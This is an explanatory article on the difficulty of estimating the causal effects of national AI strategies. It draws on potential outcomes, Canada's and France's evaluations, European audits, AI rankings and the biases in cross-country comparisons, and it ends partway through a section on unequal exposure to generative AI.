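# Can the Causal Effects of National AI Strategies Be Evaluated?

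## National AI strategies and what it means to ask for their effect

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for artificial intelligence (AI). It usually combines research money, new institutions, training, computing infrastructure and rules. Canada published the first one in March 2017. Faveri and Bhasin (2026) checked 205 states for *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* and found that 95 had a strategy by the end of 2025. Governments often credit these plans with large results, such as jobs, economic growth and wider use of AI by firms. Testing such a claim first requires defining "the effect of the strategy", because the phrase can refer to several different things.

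### What the plans contain and how they spread

Canada's first plan was small and narrow. In its March 2017 budget, the Government of Canada (2017) proposed C$125 million to attract and keep top academics, train more graduate students in AI, and get the research centres in Montréal, Toronto–Waterloo and Edmonton working together. It put the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, in charge of the money. Most of it, C$86.5 million, was for recruiting and retaining talent through research chairs, which are posts for individual professors (Mann, 2018, *CIFAR unveils first cohort of AI chairs*). The Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* page lists another C$443.8 million from the 2021 budget and C$174 million from late 2024 for a second phase, which also covers technical standards and helping businesses use AI.

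The plan that Prime Minister Mark Carney launched on 4 June 2026 is much broader. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), subtitled *AI for All*, has six pillars: protection from harm, skills, adoption by firms and public services, domestic computing, growth capital for Canadian AI companies, and international partnerships. It promises new privacy law, a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products, free AI courses, a public supercomputer, support for small firms that adopt AI, and government purchases from Canadian suppliers. A study of "the Canadian AI strategy" could therefore be about either a C$125 million academic recruitment programme or most of the country's technology policy.

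Dutton (2018) found in *Building an AI World*, a survey published by CIFAR, that 17 more governments had followed Canada by December 2018. Nine of the 18 plans included funding and specific policies. The other nine were guiding documents that set objectives for later policy and had no funding at first. Dutton sorted the plans' contents into eight policy areas, from scientific research to AI in government. Only five plans touched on all eight, seven touched on four or fewer, and no two had identical priorities. Australia's budget was under US$25 million, while South Korea's was nearly US$2 billion.

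Adoption then sped up. Faveri and Bhasin count 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, with another 30 strategies in preparation. More of the later adopters are emerging economies, which produced more than half of the new strategies in 2024, according to *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

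These counts depend on definitions. Dutton required a set of *coordinated* policies aimed at AI, so he left out Brazil and the Czech Republic, whose wider digital or innovation strategies merely included AI. Faveri and Bhasin required a document strictly about AI that covers the whole country, even if it is called an "action plan". Researchers who want to estimate the effect of having a strategy must first sort countries into those with and without one, and they could reasonably disagree about how to do so.

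### What would have happened otherwise

The standard way to define an effect uses two *potential outcomes*. For example, the outcome might be the share of a country's firms that use AI three years after some date. Y(1) is that share if the government adopts a strategy, and Y(0) is the share in the same country at the same time if it does not. The effect of the strategy on that country is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0).

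Canada adopted a strategy, so its statisticians can measure Y(1), its outcome with a strategy, but not Y(0), its outcome without one. Y(0) for a country that did adopt is the *counterfactual*, and every method of evaluating a strategy must estimate it from something else. More data of the same kind will not help. *Reorganizing Graduate Statistical Inference for Modern Biostatistical Practice* (2026), a paper on teaching statistics, makes the general point that even the full distribution of the observed data is usually not enough to determine a counterfactual quantity without causal assumptions.

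The Canadian government's main target for 2034 is to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60%. If Canada meets it, the share will have risen by 48 percentage points, but the effect of the strategy will be the difference between 60% and the share that would have used AI without it. That share would surely have risen too. In the strategy itself, the government cites a Statistics Canada finding that 14.5% of businesses already planned to use AI by mid-2026. If the share would have reached 45% by 2034 without the strategy, the effect would be 15 points.

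Comparing countries with and without strategies does not easily solve this problem, as the example below shows. It gives the percentage of firms using AI in four imaginary countries, including a column that researchers can never fully observe in practice.

| Country | Adopts a strategy? | Y(1) | Y(0) | Effect | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 30 | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| B | Yes | 20 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
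| C | No | 14 | 11 | 3 | 11 |
| D | No | 10 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

The true effects on A and B are 6 points and 2 points, so their mean is 4. This is the *average effect on the treated* (ATT), the mean difference between the adopters' actual outcomes and the outcomes they would have had without the policy. A researcher who sees only the last column would compare the adopters' average of 25 with the non-adopters' average of 10 and report an effect of 15. That estimate is 11 points too high because A and B would have been ahead even without the policy, with an average Y(0) of 21 against the non-adopters' 10.

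Perhaps A and B would have been ahead because they have strong computer science departments. Their governments then have a lobby for an AI strategy and something to build it on, and their firms have graduates to hire whether or not a strategy exists. A *confounder* is something that affects both the outcome and whether or when a country adopts a policy. Canada is an example. In the 2017 budget, the government credited "strong public support for research programs" and the expertise of Canadian universities with having already made the country a leader in AI. The strength that prompted the strategy would have kept producing results without it.

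The table also gives two defensible answers to "how well do strategies work?" The average effect is 4 points among the adopters and 3 points across all four countries. The second figure is more useful to a government that wants to know what would happen if every country adopted a strategy. Researchers have to choose which one to estimate. The exact quantity a study tries to estimate (the effect of what, on what, for whom, over what period) is its *estimand*. In the example, the ATT is the average effect of adopting a strategy instead of none, on the share of firms using AI, in the two adopting countries, after three years.

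Drug researchers use a formal checklist to define an estimand, the effect a study aims to estimate. *The Estimand Framework and Causal Inference* (2024) explains that, since an international guideline on clinical trials took up the idea, they have specified the population, treatments, endpoint, summary measure and "intercurrent events". These are events after treatment starts, such as a patient switching drugs, that make the result harder to interpret. National strategies have many of them. Canada's second phase began in 2021, a year before its first was due to end, so anyone estimating the first phase's effect to 2025 must decide whether to include the second phase's effect.

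The period over which an effect is measured matters just as much, because a policy's effects can grow or fade for years after it starts, and countries that adopt late may do better by learning from early ones. *Choosing an analytic approach*, a guide to evaluating the policies of US states, recommends checking for both before picking a method. Public claims often leave the period vague. The Canadian government's list of expected outcomes includes a 3% increase in GDP, worth nearly C$200 billion, but gives no date. Hemmadi and Osman (2026), in *Canada’s new AI strategy sets lofty goals for adoption and growth*, reported the sum as a cumulative total by 2031. A gain of C$200 billion spread over five years is much smaller than a gain of C$200 billion every year.

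### Announcement, bundle and instrument

The effect of a national AI strategy can mean the effect of publishing the plan, of everything the government did under it, or of one programme within it. Each has its own counterfactual, so each needs a different comparison.

| Question | Treatment | Counterfactual | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Publishing the plan | The same programmes and money, with no published plan | Countries with similar spending and no plan; outcomes just before and just after publication |
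| Bundle | Everything the government does under the plan | Whatever it would have done about AI anyway | Countries without a strategy that were on a similar path |
| Instrument | One grant, chair or computer | The same strategy without that award | Similar researchers or firms in the same country who went without |

An announcement could have an effect by itself. Investors may read it as a promise, researchers may consider it when choosing where to work, and ministries may start to coordinate. The unfunded guiding documents in Dutton's survey come closest to a pure announcement, because at first nothing else was in place that could have an effect. But by late 2018, five of the nine governments with such documents, including China, Japan and Finland, had begun to carry them out. From then on, comparing those countries with ones that published nothing combines the effect of the announcement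 with the effect of the spending.

When ministers credit "our AI strategy" with something, they usually mean the whole bundle of policies. Evaluators can sometimes estimate the effect of a package well without learning what each part contributed. In the Communities That Care study, which *Prevention Science and Health Equity* describes, researchers randomly assigned communities either to a set of programmes against youth drug use and delinquency or to no intervention. They could measure the effect of the package but not of each programme, because the communities got the programmes together. Evaluators of AI strategies face the same problem and have no randomisation to help. The bundles also differ from country to country, so an average effect of "having a strategy" is an average over different treatments. Interference can bias comparisons between countries too, because one country's policy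 can change outcomes in another by drawing away its researchers.

An evaluator can learn little about the effect of research funding by comparing strategies that include it with strategies that don't, because 71 of the 74 strategy documents that Faveri and Bhasin coded include support for national AI research, which leaves only three for comparison. The same approach looks more promising for legislation, since fewer than 30 of the documents focus on it, but countries that choose to legislate surely differ in other ways.

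The natural way to evaluate a single instrument is through a comparison within the country. Canada's AI Compute Access Fund helps firms pay for processing power. Hemmadi and Osman reported that it had more applicants than it could serve and had awarded C$66 million of its original C$300 million to 44 companies. Unsuccessful applicants are a far better comparison for those 44 than the average Canadian firm, let alone the average firm in a country without a strategy, because they too wanted the computing power enough to apply. But differences between firms, rather than between countries, would still confound the comparison if officials picked the most promising companies, which would have grown faster anyway.

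The separate effects of every grant and chair need not sum to the effect of the whole strategy, because instruments can help or hinder each other. A professor with a new chair, for example, may achieve little without a large computer. Evaluators of tobacco policy have met a similar difficulty when taxes and smoking bans are introduced together, because each policy confounds the estimate for the other. *Strengthening tobacco control research* describes one remedy, which is to evaluate "clusters" of policies. This gives a better estimate of their combined effect but does not isolate the effect of each policy. So a good result for a chairs programme is weak evidence that a whole strategy succeeded, and a disappointing national total does not show that the chairs failed.

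### "No strategy" is rarely no policy

The counterfactual in the bundle question is awkward because a government without an AI strategy seldom does nothing about AI. In 2018, Dutton put the United States and Russia in a separate group of countries with related policies but no coordinated strategy, and noted that both funded a great deal of AI research through their militaries. Stanford HAI estimates that US public investment in AI contracts and grants totaled about US$20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024, with much of the rise after 2020. A dataset for 2018 that records only whether a country has a strategy would code Canada as 1 for its C$125 million strategy and the United States as 0.

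Canada had an AI policy before it had a national AI strategy. For years CIFAR had run a research programme, Learning in Machines & Brains, that the government credited in the 2017 budget with pioneering deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. The overlap between the strategy and existing policy is greater in 2026. According to Hemmadi and Osman, much of the new strategy's money will flow through existing federal programmes. The strategy also includes a C$500 million lending and advice scheme for small firms that a public bank had announced in April, two months before the launch. If the scheme would have gone ahead regardless, it belongs in the counterfactual, and its results are not effects of the strategy. For most countries today, the sensible comparison is between the strategy and the policies that would have continued without it.

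### When a strategy begins, and how much of it there is

Most methods for estimating an effect need a start date to separate "before" from "after", and Canada's 2017 strategy has several possible ones. In the budget tables, the government booked the entire C$125 million to fiscal year 2016–17, which was already "almost-ended", as Higher Education Strategy Associates' *2017 Budget Commentary* (2017) pointed out. Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a news release of 30 March, places the finance minister at the opening of the Vector Institute in Toronto, one of the three institutes the strategy supports. CIFAR (2018) named the first 29 chairs on 3 December 2018, about 20 months after the announcement. With yearly data, a researcher could defend either 2017 or 2018 as the first year of treatment, and a literal reading of the budget table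 would give 2016. The start of the second phase is also unclear. The government dates it from 2021, while Faveri and Bhasin refer to Canada's "updated 2022 strategy".

If people see a policy coming, its effects can begin before any of these dates. The Canadian government held national consultations in 2025, received more than 11,000 submissions and released the main findings in February 2026, all before the strategy's launch that year (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). A firm that expects help with the cost of AI tools may delay buying them, which lowers the "before" figure and makes the strategy look better than it is. A researcher who moves to Canada early, in the hope of a chair, raises that figure and makes the strategy look worse.

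Statisticians usually deal with this by assuming "no anticipation". Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, argue that the label is misleading. Read literally, it means that future treatments do not change past outcomes, which is always true. Researchers instead need to assume that the *decision* to adopt the policy, and people's knowledge of it, changed nothing before the policy took effect. For AI strategies, this is again the distinction between announcement and implementation, and the assumption looks doubtful when a government has consulted the public months before the launch.

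One way to handle anticipation is to use an earlier baseline. If people could have reacted up to δ periods before a policy starts in period e, the last unaffected period is e − δ − 1 instead of e − 1. *Instrumented Difference-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2024) works through a version of this. For a strategy that starts in 2026, with one year of anticipation, the baseline year becomes 2024. But the researcher has to know δ, and nobody publishes the date on which firms began to expect the strategy.

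Slow spending also makes it unclear when to stop measuring a strategy's effect. Suppose a strategy has no effect for two years, while officials set up programmes, and then keeps adoption 3 points higher than it would otherwise have been for the next three. The average effect over the five years is 1.8 points. An evaluator who stops after two years would correctly find no effect up to that point, but would be wrong to conclude that the strategy had none.

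An evaluation also has to measure the dose, meaning how much treatment a country received. Sources differ on the dose for Canada's 2026 strategy. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) reports more than C$2 billion in spending, including both old and new measures. iPhone in Canada's *Behind Ottawa’s New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026), a technology news site's own tally, reports about C$2.86 billion in new money and C$6.6 billion once previously announced funds are included. For the same economic outcome, the estimated effect per dollar would differ by a factor of more than two between the site's two totals.

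### Outputs, outcomes and impacts

A claim about a strategy's effect should also specify whether it concerns outputs, outcomes or impacts. *Outputs* are what a programme directly delivers, such as money spent, people trained and computers built. *Outcomes* are the changes in behaviour that the programme is meant to bring about, such as more firms using AI. *Impacts* are the wider consequences that justify the effort, such as higher productivity or fewer people harmed by unsafe systems.

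The Canadian government has set output, outcome and impact targets for *AI for All*. The output target is for AI courses to reach 1 million post-secondary students and more than 3,000 educators, the outcome target is to raise business use of AI from 12% to 60%, and the impact target is a 3% increase in GDP. The government has also promised C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The output there would be evaluations of AI models, and the impact would be harms that did not occur, which nobody can count directly.

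Outputs are the easiest results to attribute because the government delivers them itself, but an output is not necessarily an effect. CIFAR announced that about half of its first 29 chairs were taking up their first faculty positions in Canada. The 29 appointments are an output, while their causal effect depends on how many of the chairs would have worked elsewhere without the money, which could be anywhere from none to all of them. Results further along the chain also depend on other influences, such as exchange rates, foreign AI products, and the general state of the economy. Publication of a strategy comes before even the outputs, and Stanford HAI warns that its map of national strategies reflects "policy intent rather than actual progress".

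The government's own forecasts show how hard it is to attribute progress on the GDP target to the strategy. It expects wider use of AI to raise labour productivity by 0.3% to 1.1% a year "even before the Strategy's impacts", a counterfactual of a kind that few governments publish. Over five years those rates compound to between 1.5% and 5.6%. This range is about four percentage points wide, which is more than the three points the government hopes the strategy will add.

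## What governments' own evaluations have measured

Some governments evaluate their AI strategies after launch and publish the results. None of the official evaluations and audits described here estimates a strategy's effect, because none compares the country with a credible approximation of what would have happened without the strategy. Their evidence mostly covers spending, delivery and the opinions of funding recipients, though it can still rule out some claims about effects.

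### Canada's evaluation of its second phase

Canadian rules required an evaluation of the C$443.8 million second phase (2021 to 2031) of the country's AI strategy. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department that leads the strategy, had its own audit and evaluation branch produce the *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025).

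The evaluators started from a *logic model*, a chart of the steps officials expect to lead from funded activities to final benefits. In this one, joint projects between researchers and firms should make firms better at using AI and, in turn, bring economic and social benefits. For each step, the evaluators assessed how far the expected change had happened, using documents and published literature, the programmes' own performance data, four case studies, five online surveys and 38 interviews.

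Most of the evaluation's lines of evidence depended on people with a stake in the strategy, so they were not independent checks on one another. Fourteen of the 38 interviewees were executives or board members of organisations that received money to deliver the strategy, 15 were CIFAR chairs or scientific advisers, six were ISED managers, and three sat on its national programme committee. The evaluators chose the case studies in consultation with stakeholders. They surveyed people who had benefited from the funding but no unsuccessful applicants.

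The surveys also depended on who replied:

| Group surveyed | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR AI chairs | 72 of 120 | 60% |
| Recipients of money for industry "cluster" projects | 34 of 61 | 56% |
| Industry partners of Mila (Montréal) | 68 of 228 | 30% |
| Industry partners of the Vector Institute (Toronto) | 34 of 112 | 30% |
| Industry partners of Amii (Edmonton) | 67 of 334 | 20% |

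Firms that benefited a lot from an institute are probably more willing to fill in its questionnaire than firms that lost interest. If so, the 67 Amii partners who replied gave more positive answers than all 334 would have.

The evaluators compared much of the performance data with targets, some of which were too easy to mean much. The three institutes were supposed to have 250 active partnerships by March 2026, but they already had 314 in 2021–22, the first year in the data. They could have lost a fifth of them and still met the target. They also had 175 active research teams that year, already above the target of 150.

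The job figures better illustrate how much depends on the source. The cluster projects' activity reports forecast 562 new jobs by 2025–26. When ISED surveyed the recipients, they reported an average of 3.6 extra full-time jobs per project, or 162 jobs across 45 projects. ISED attributed the slow progress to delays. Neither figure excludes jobs that these firms would have created anyway.

The evaluators used a comparison group only to assess how efficiently the delivery organisations spent their money. They compared the organisations' wages, overheads and private funding with those of other organisations that ISED funds. They had no comparison group for any of the outcomes.

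### Asking recipients what they would have done

ISED listed attribution as one of the evaluation's two limitations, because many other federal AI programmes were running at the same time. These included a C$2 billion computing strategy, a C$200 million regional AI initiative and a C$100 million programme to help firms develop and test AI. To address this, the evaluators asked "various ecosystem stakeholders" in more detail about the specific impact of the strategy's funding.

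Among recipients of cluster funding, 38% said their project would not have gone ahead without it. Among the chairs funded by CIFAR, 42% said their research would not have happened without that funding, and about half said the scope, quality or timing of their research would have suffered.

These answers rely on recipients' memory and imagination to estimate what would have happened without the funding. A firm that says it would have dropped its project cannot know whether an investor would have turned up six months later. Recipients also have a reason to say the funding mattered, because the department asking the question funds them, and interviewees told the evaluators that Canada needed to renew its investment. They need not be lying, since people who have spent three years on a funded project can easily believe that it depended on the funding.

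Non-response makes these percentages less certain than they appear. The 42% of chairs is about 30 of the 72 who replied. The true share among all 120 chairs could be anywhere from 25%, if all 48 who did not reply would have said that their research would have happened anyway, to 65%, if all 48 would have said the opposite. This range assumes that every answer is accurate.

A bigger problem is that the question is about individual projects, and funding can determine whether a project exists while having little effect on the country. Even if all 30 chairs are right that their projects would not have existed without the funding, they would presumably have done other research instead, perhaps in Canada and perhaps nearly as good. Likewise, a firm that hires three engineers for a funded project may take them from another Canadian firm.

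Of the chairs who replied to the survey, 61% had considered a similar position abroad, which makes it plausible that the programme kept some researchers in Canada. But considering a job is different from having an offer, and ISED did not report how many would have gone abroad.

Still, the answers are useful, especially those that recipients had no incentive to give. Roughly three in five cluster recipients said their project would have gone ahead in some form without the funding, mostly on a smaller scale or later, with an average delay of 1.7 years. The money therefore probably affected the speed and size of most of these projects, and counting every funded project as a result of the strategy would overstate its effect even by the recipients' own account. About a third of recipients said they would have sought other federal funding. If they would have received it, part of the strategy's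 apparent effect was to move projects from one federal budget to another.

The evaluation is most convincing on delivery, which can be assessed without a counterfactual. The evaluators compared planned and actual dates for a project to give AI researchers more computing power, and found that most of its activities were one to two years late. Because of these delays, 2023 is too early to look for the project's effect.

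### What French auditors could and could not trace

The closest French equivalent is *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, which is independent of the ministries whose spending it examines. For this report, the Cour's staff investigated about twenty organisations and interviewed about fifty people.

The Cour found that the government announced the second phase of its strategy in November 2021 without any overall evaluation of the first. The Cour published its own evaluation of the research part of phase one in April 2023. The government launched a third phase in February 2025, again without a thorough evaluation of the earlier ones.

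Even the cost of phase one is uncertain. The Cour's best estimate is that the state committed just under €1.3 billion between 2018 and 2022, out of about €1.5 billion planned. Officials had great difficulty reconstructing the figures, largely because the money came from existing general funds and they had to decide what share of each belonged to the AI strategy. The Cour could not establish a reliable figure for private contributions. Researchers therefore could not precisely calculate the first phase's effect per euro.

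Phase two had cleaner accounts, which show how little of it had happened:

| Second phase of the French strategy | € million |
|---|---|
| State funding announced in November 2021 | about 1,500 |
| Finally programmed | 1,055 |
| Committed by 30 June 2025 | 830 |
| Paid out by 30 June 2025 | 289 |

The Cour reports that 35% of the committed money had been spent, which is 27% of the programmed budget. The largest item was €360 million for nine university research and training centres called AI Clusters. The government announced them in November 2021 and first committed money to them in November 2024. A study that dated the treatment from the announcement would count as treated three years in which the government had committed no money to the centres.

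The accounts can also help rule out some effects. The stated aim of the second phase was to spread AI through the economy, but only €10 million, 1% of the budget, went to helping firms adopt it. The Cour concluded that the hoped-for acceleration had not happened. If French firms adopt AI much faster over the next few years, that €10 million is unlikely to be the main reason.

In a smaller scheme from phase one, the "AI Challenges", companies and public bodies set problems for AI developers to solve. A ministry evaluation that the Cour cites found that these sponsors adopted the resulting technology in only about one case in ten. Nobody measured how many would have adopted it without the scheme, but even if none would have, the scheme raised adoption among them by only about 10 percentage points.

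The Cour recommended a thorough evaluation of the main programmes since 2018. Eight months later, Valentin, a member of the National Assembly, was still asking the government in a written question, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, to account for both phases of the strategy, objective by objective. One objective he named was for France to win 10% to 15% of the world market for embedded AI by 2025.

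### Audits across Europe

Measurement is weak outside France too. For the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) by EUROSAI, the European association of national audit offices, 12 members asked their governments a shared list of more than 92 questions between May 2024 and December 2025. Israel's audit office coordinated the work, and France's Cour took part. The questions covered each government's readiness for AI and its own use of AI, not whether its strategy had changed the economy.

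Only 45% of the countries that answered had a clearly defined AI budget. The others spread AI spending across wider digital or departmental budgets, so the uncertainty over the French first phase may be fairly typical. While 78% reported that AI had raised public sector productivity, 44% had some mechanism for assessing what their AI projects achieved. The samples are tiny, and these last two figures correspond to about seven and four countries out of nine. If the same nine answered both questions, at least three governments reported gains without a mechanism for measuring them.

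Five of the six governments that listed any indicators included efficiency indicators (productivity, workload or the use of resources), but only two included the accuracy of the AI system. A project that halved the time taken to process a benefit claim but doubled the error rate would look successful on the efficiency indicators. EUROSAI reasonably concluded that governments are putting AI into use faster than they are learning to prove its impact.

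The European Court of Auditors, the EU's own auditor, reached similar conclusions about the European Commission in *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024). It examined how the Commission had coordinated the EU's AI plans of 2018 and 2021 and carried out EU-funded work on AI research and deployment (Pingen, 2024, *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts*). It judged the plans' investment targets too vague and found that coordination with member states had limited effects. Kroet (2024), in *Commission should invest more in AI, auditors say*, reported that the Commission had also failed to monitor investment systematically.

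According to the European Court of Auditors, the EU's main target was €20 billion of public and private investment over 2018–2020, and then €20 billion a year over the following decade. Total investment would be a poor measure of what the plans achieved even if it were recorded perfectly, because it adds the policy (public money) to one of its intended results (private money). Europe could also meet the target because of a global AI boom that EU policy did not cause.

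In its reply, the Council of the EU agreed that AI projects need measurable targets and indicators, but asked that these not add to the burden on beneficiaries and governments. This concern is fair, but it conflicts with good evaluation. The most valuable data often come from firms that applied and were turned down, and these firms have the least reason to fill in forms.

### Choosing what to monitor

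Many strategies name no indicators. Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025) report in *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that within the EU only Finland, France and Hungary had set performance indicators for their strategies' results, and that only a few countries elsewhere, including Canada and South Korea, had done so.

They also propose a method for choosing indicators and try it on Brazil. They began with 56 candidates from a Brazilian research centre and checked how often each appeared in the strategies of 12 other countries. They then added useful indicators from the strategies that relied most on numbers, considered which would be feasible to collect, and ended up with 30. They matched these to the nine themes of Brazil's strategy to find themes that nobody is monitoring, as well as important indicators that fit no theme and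 may point to something the strategy has missed.

This is a sensible way to find gaps, but the policy may not be able to change a popular indicator. Estimating effects depends less on an indicator's popularity than on having data from several years before the strategy began, as a baseline, and data collected in the same way in other countries, for comparison.

France chose the four summary indicators for the second phase of its strategy only in 2024, more than two years after announcing that phase. The Cour found that officials used them to communicate results and updated them only once a year, too seldom for day-to-day management. The national coordinator relied more on consulting experts, partly because indicators in such a fast-moving field risked going out of date. Consulting experts is a reasonable way to steer a programme, but it produces little evidence for a later evaluation.

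### Why rankings make poor outcomes

One of the four French indicators is France's place in world AI rankings, and Canada also set ranking targets. Both governments use the Global AI Index from Tortoise Media, a British news company, and Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy ranking. Each index combines dozens of measures, such as research papers, skilled workers and private investment, into one score for each country.

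Canada's targets were to rank fourth or better among the G7 countries on the Tortoise index and second on the Stanford index. It ranked third on both in 2022–23 and 2023–24, so ISED recorded the first target as met and the second as missed. A supporter of the strategy could cite the first result and a critic the second, but the results differed because officials had set different targets.

A rank also depends on what other countries do. ISED cites rankings by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, in which Canada fell from second in the world for top AI researchers in 2019 to sixth in 2022. Its share of the most elite group dropped from 10% to 3%. ISED says Canada's research capacity still grew over the period, but more slowly than other countries' did. The chairs programme could have had a large positive effect even though Canada's rank fell, since the rank might have fallen further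 without it.

Compilers can change a rank without anything changing in the countries themselves, by giving the parts of the score different weights. In this invented example, country P is strong on talent and country Q on investment:

| Country | Talent | Investment | Score if talent counts for 60% | Score if talent counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 40 | 64 | 56 |
| Q | 50 | 65 | 56 | 59 |

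P leads under the first set of weights and Q under the second. If the compilers switched from the first set to the second in the year after Q published an AI strategy, Q's government could announce that Q had overtaken P. Adding or dropping a measure can have the same result.

The most serious problem for evaluation is that some indices count policy itself. ISED's glossary lists government commitment to AI among the things the Tortoise index assesses. Suppose this commitment made up a tenth of the score, and publishing a strategy moved a country from 0 to 100 on it. The country would gain 10 points on the day of publication, before any researcher or firm had done anything differently. A study that used the score as its outcome would report those points as an effect of the strategy, although they reflect only its publication.

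France's rise on the Tortoise index is hard to interpret. The Cour reports that France went from 13th in September 2024 to fifth in September 2025, and lists this among the early successes in research and training. But by the end of June 2025, the state had paid out only €136 million of the €688 million it had planned for research and training in phase two. The rise could be a delayed effect of phase one, but it could also reflect the growth of French generative-AI companies, a change in the index or a bad year for the countries France overtook. The Cour also said it was too early to judge lasting effects.

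EUROSAI used the indices more ambitiously, comparing several of them across the participating countries. Its auditors found that human capital consistently correlated with AI readiness, but the indices score talent, so some of that correlation is built in. The auditors also concluded that countries that had invested heavily in infrastructure, without matching progress in business or research, "saw limited AI impact". This is a causal claim, and a correlation between index scores cannot support it because the dozen countries differ in many other ways.

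An evaluator can do better by tracking one component of the index directly. The share of firms that use AI, for example, does not fall when another country does well, and it includes no points for publishing a plan. But its definition has to stay the same over time. France has separate targets for AI systems built or adapted for a particular firm (20% of firms with more than ten people by 2030) and for off-the-shelf products (40%). If a government measured the first kind of use one year and the second a few years later, its reported adoption rate could double without any firm changing what it does.

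## Why comparisons between countries are hard

The official evaluations had no comparison group for their outcomes. Other countries are the obvious choice, but comparing them is hard for four reasons: governments choose when to adopt a strategy, other large changes happen in the same years, one country's policy can affect its neighbours, and most strategies are small relative to the economies they are supposed to change.

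### Governments choose when to adopt

In the four-country example earlier, the adopters led the non-adopters by 15 points, of which only 4 were the effect of a strategy. The general formula is:

observed gap = ATT + (adopters' average Y(0) − non-adopters' average Y(0))

The term in brackets is *selection bias*. It is positive if the adopters would have done better than the others anyway, and negative if they would have done worse.

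Researchers can remove part of this bias by comparing changes instead of levels. If Canada has always had more AI researchers per head than Italy, that fixed lead drops out when they compare growth in the two countries. Any difference in how fast the two would have grown without a strategy remains, and that depends on why the government acted when it did. Suppose employment in AI firms grows by 5% a year in the comparison countries, and a strategy always adds 1 percentage point to growth:

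| AI sector when the government adopts | Growth without a strategy | Growth with one | Estimated effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already rising fast | 8% | 9% | +4 |
| In lasting decline | 2% | 3% | −2 |
| About to recover from one bad year | 9% | 10% | +5 |

A government that adopts an AI strategy after a bad year will often see a recovery that would have happened anyway. In a comparison with other countries, that recovery will look like an effect of the strategy.

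Some governments adopted AI strategies while their country's AI patenting was rising, and others while it was falling. *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity* (Liu, Moshirian and colleagues) shows that Japan filed nearly half of the world's AI patent applications in the 1990s and then declined for decades, while China overtook the United States in 2018 and filed about half of the world total in 2019. Both governments had published strategies by the end of 2018. A simple comparison of patent counts would probably make China's strategy look very effective and Japan's look harmful, regardless of their actual effects.

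Besley and Case (2000), in *Unnatural Experiments*, argued that if US states make policy in response to economic and political conditions, researchers need to identify those conditions and control for them. For AI strategies, that means knowing what each government was reacting to.

Liu and colleagues argue that governments were not reacting to a slump, because policies take too long to prepare to coincide with a sudden decline and the official documents focus on opportunity. China's plan, for example, described AI as a new engine of economic development and Chinese research as already strong. This is a decent argument against the second and third rows of the table, although strategy documents tend to sound optimistic whatever the motive. But it makes the first row more likely. Governments that adopt a strategy because they expect their AI sector to boom will sometimes be right, and the estimated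 effect will then be too high.

Differences in cost add to this bias. Rasmusen (1998) pointed out in *Observed Choice and Optimism in Estimating the Effects of Government Policies* that governments use a policy more where it costs them less, so an analyst who treats all places as alike will overestimate its net benefit. A country with many good computer science departments can fill 150 research chairs fairly cheaply. A country without them would have to pay much more to do the same, so it should expect a lower return.

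A government may also adopt a strategy because AI has become a popular political topic. It will then probably pass other AI measures at about the same time, and the topic's popularity may attract private investors, so estimates of the strategy's effect will usually be too high. *Can Policy Changes Be Treated as Natural Experiments* uses the dates of US state elections to isolate changes in cigarette and beer taxes that were not responses to smoking or drinking. Its estimates differ considerably from conventional ones. Election dates would work less well for AI strategies, because a new government usually changes research budgets, taxes and immigration rules too.

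Suitable comparison countries are also hard to find. Half of the 34 countries with a published strategy in Brookings' *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* were EU members, and none was in Africa. Comparing early adopters with everyone else therefore largely meant comparing rich countries with poor ones. Faveri and Bhasin count only 80 of 205 states that had neither a strategy nor one in preparation by the end of 2025. Few countries similar to Germany, for example, have never adopted one.

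Cybersecurity strategies also spread quickly. Kostyuk and Sidorova (2024) count 17 countries with one by the end of 2010 and 80 more over the next eight years. When so many governments act around the same time, they are probably responding to a shared influence that may also directly affect their economies.

### Other changes in the same years

Twenty-seven countries published their first AI strategy between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, just as generative AI was spreading around the world. A shock like this does no harm to a comparison if it has the same effect in every country, because it then raises the adopter and the comparison country equally. The general rule is:

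estimated effect = true effect + (shock's effect on the adopter − shock's effect on the comparison country)

In the example below, a strategy truly raises the share of firms using AI by 3 percentage points, and generative AI raises it by 12 percentage points in the country that adopts the strategy.

| Exposure to generative AI | Change in adopter | Change in comparison country | Estimated effect |
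|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 12 + 3 = 15 points | 12 points | 3 points |
| Comparison country half as exposed | 12 + 3 = 15 points | 6 points | 9 points |

When exposure is unequal, the estimate is three times the true effect. If the comparison country were the more exposed one, the estimate would be too low and could be negative.

Exposure to AI varies widely between countries. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, scored 141 countries by combining estimates of how much working time AI could save in each occupation with data on how many people work in it. Luxembourg scored highest at 0.37 and Burundi lowest at 0.14. The share of white-collar jobs alone accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. Office and knowledge work makes up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique.

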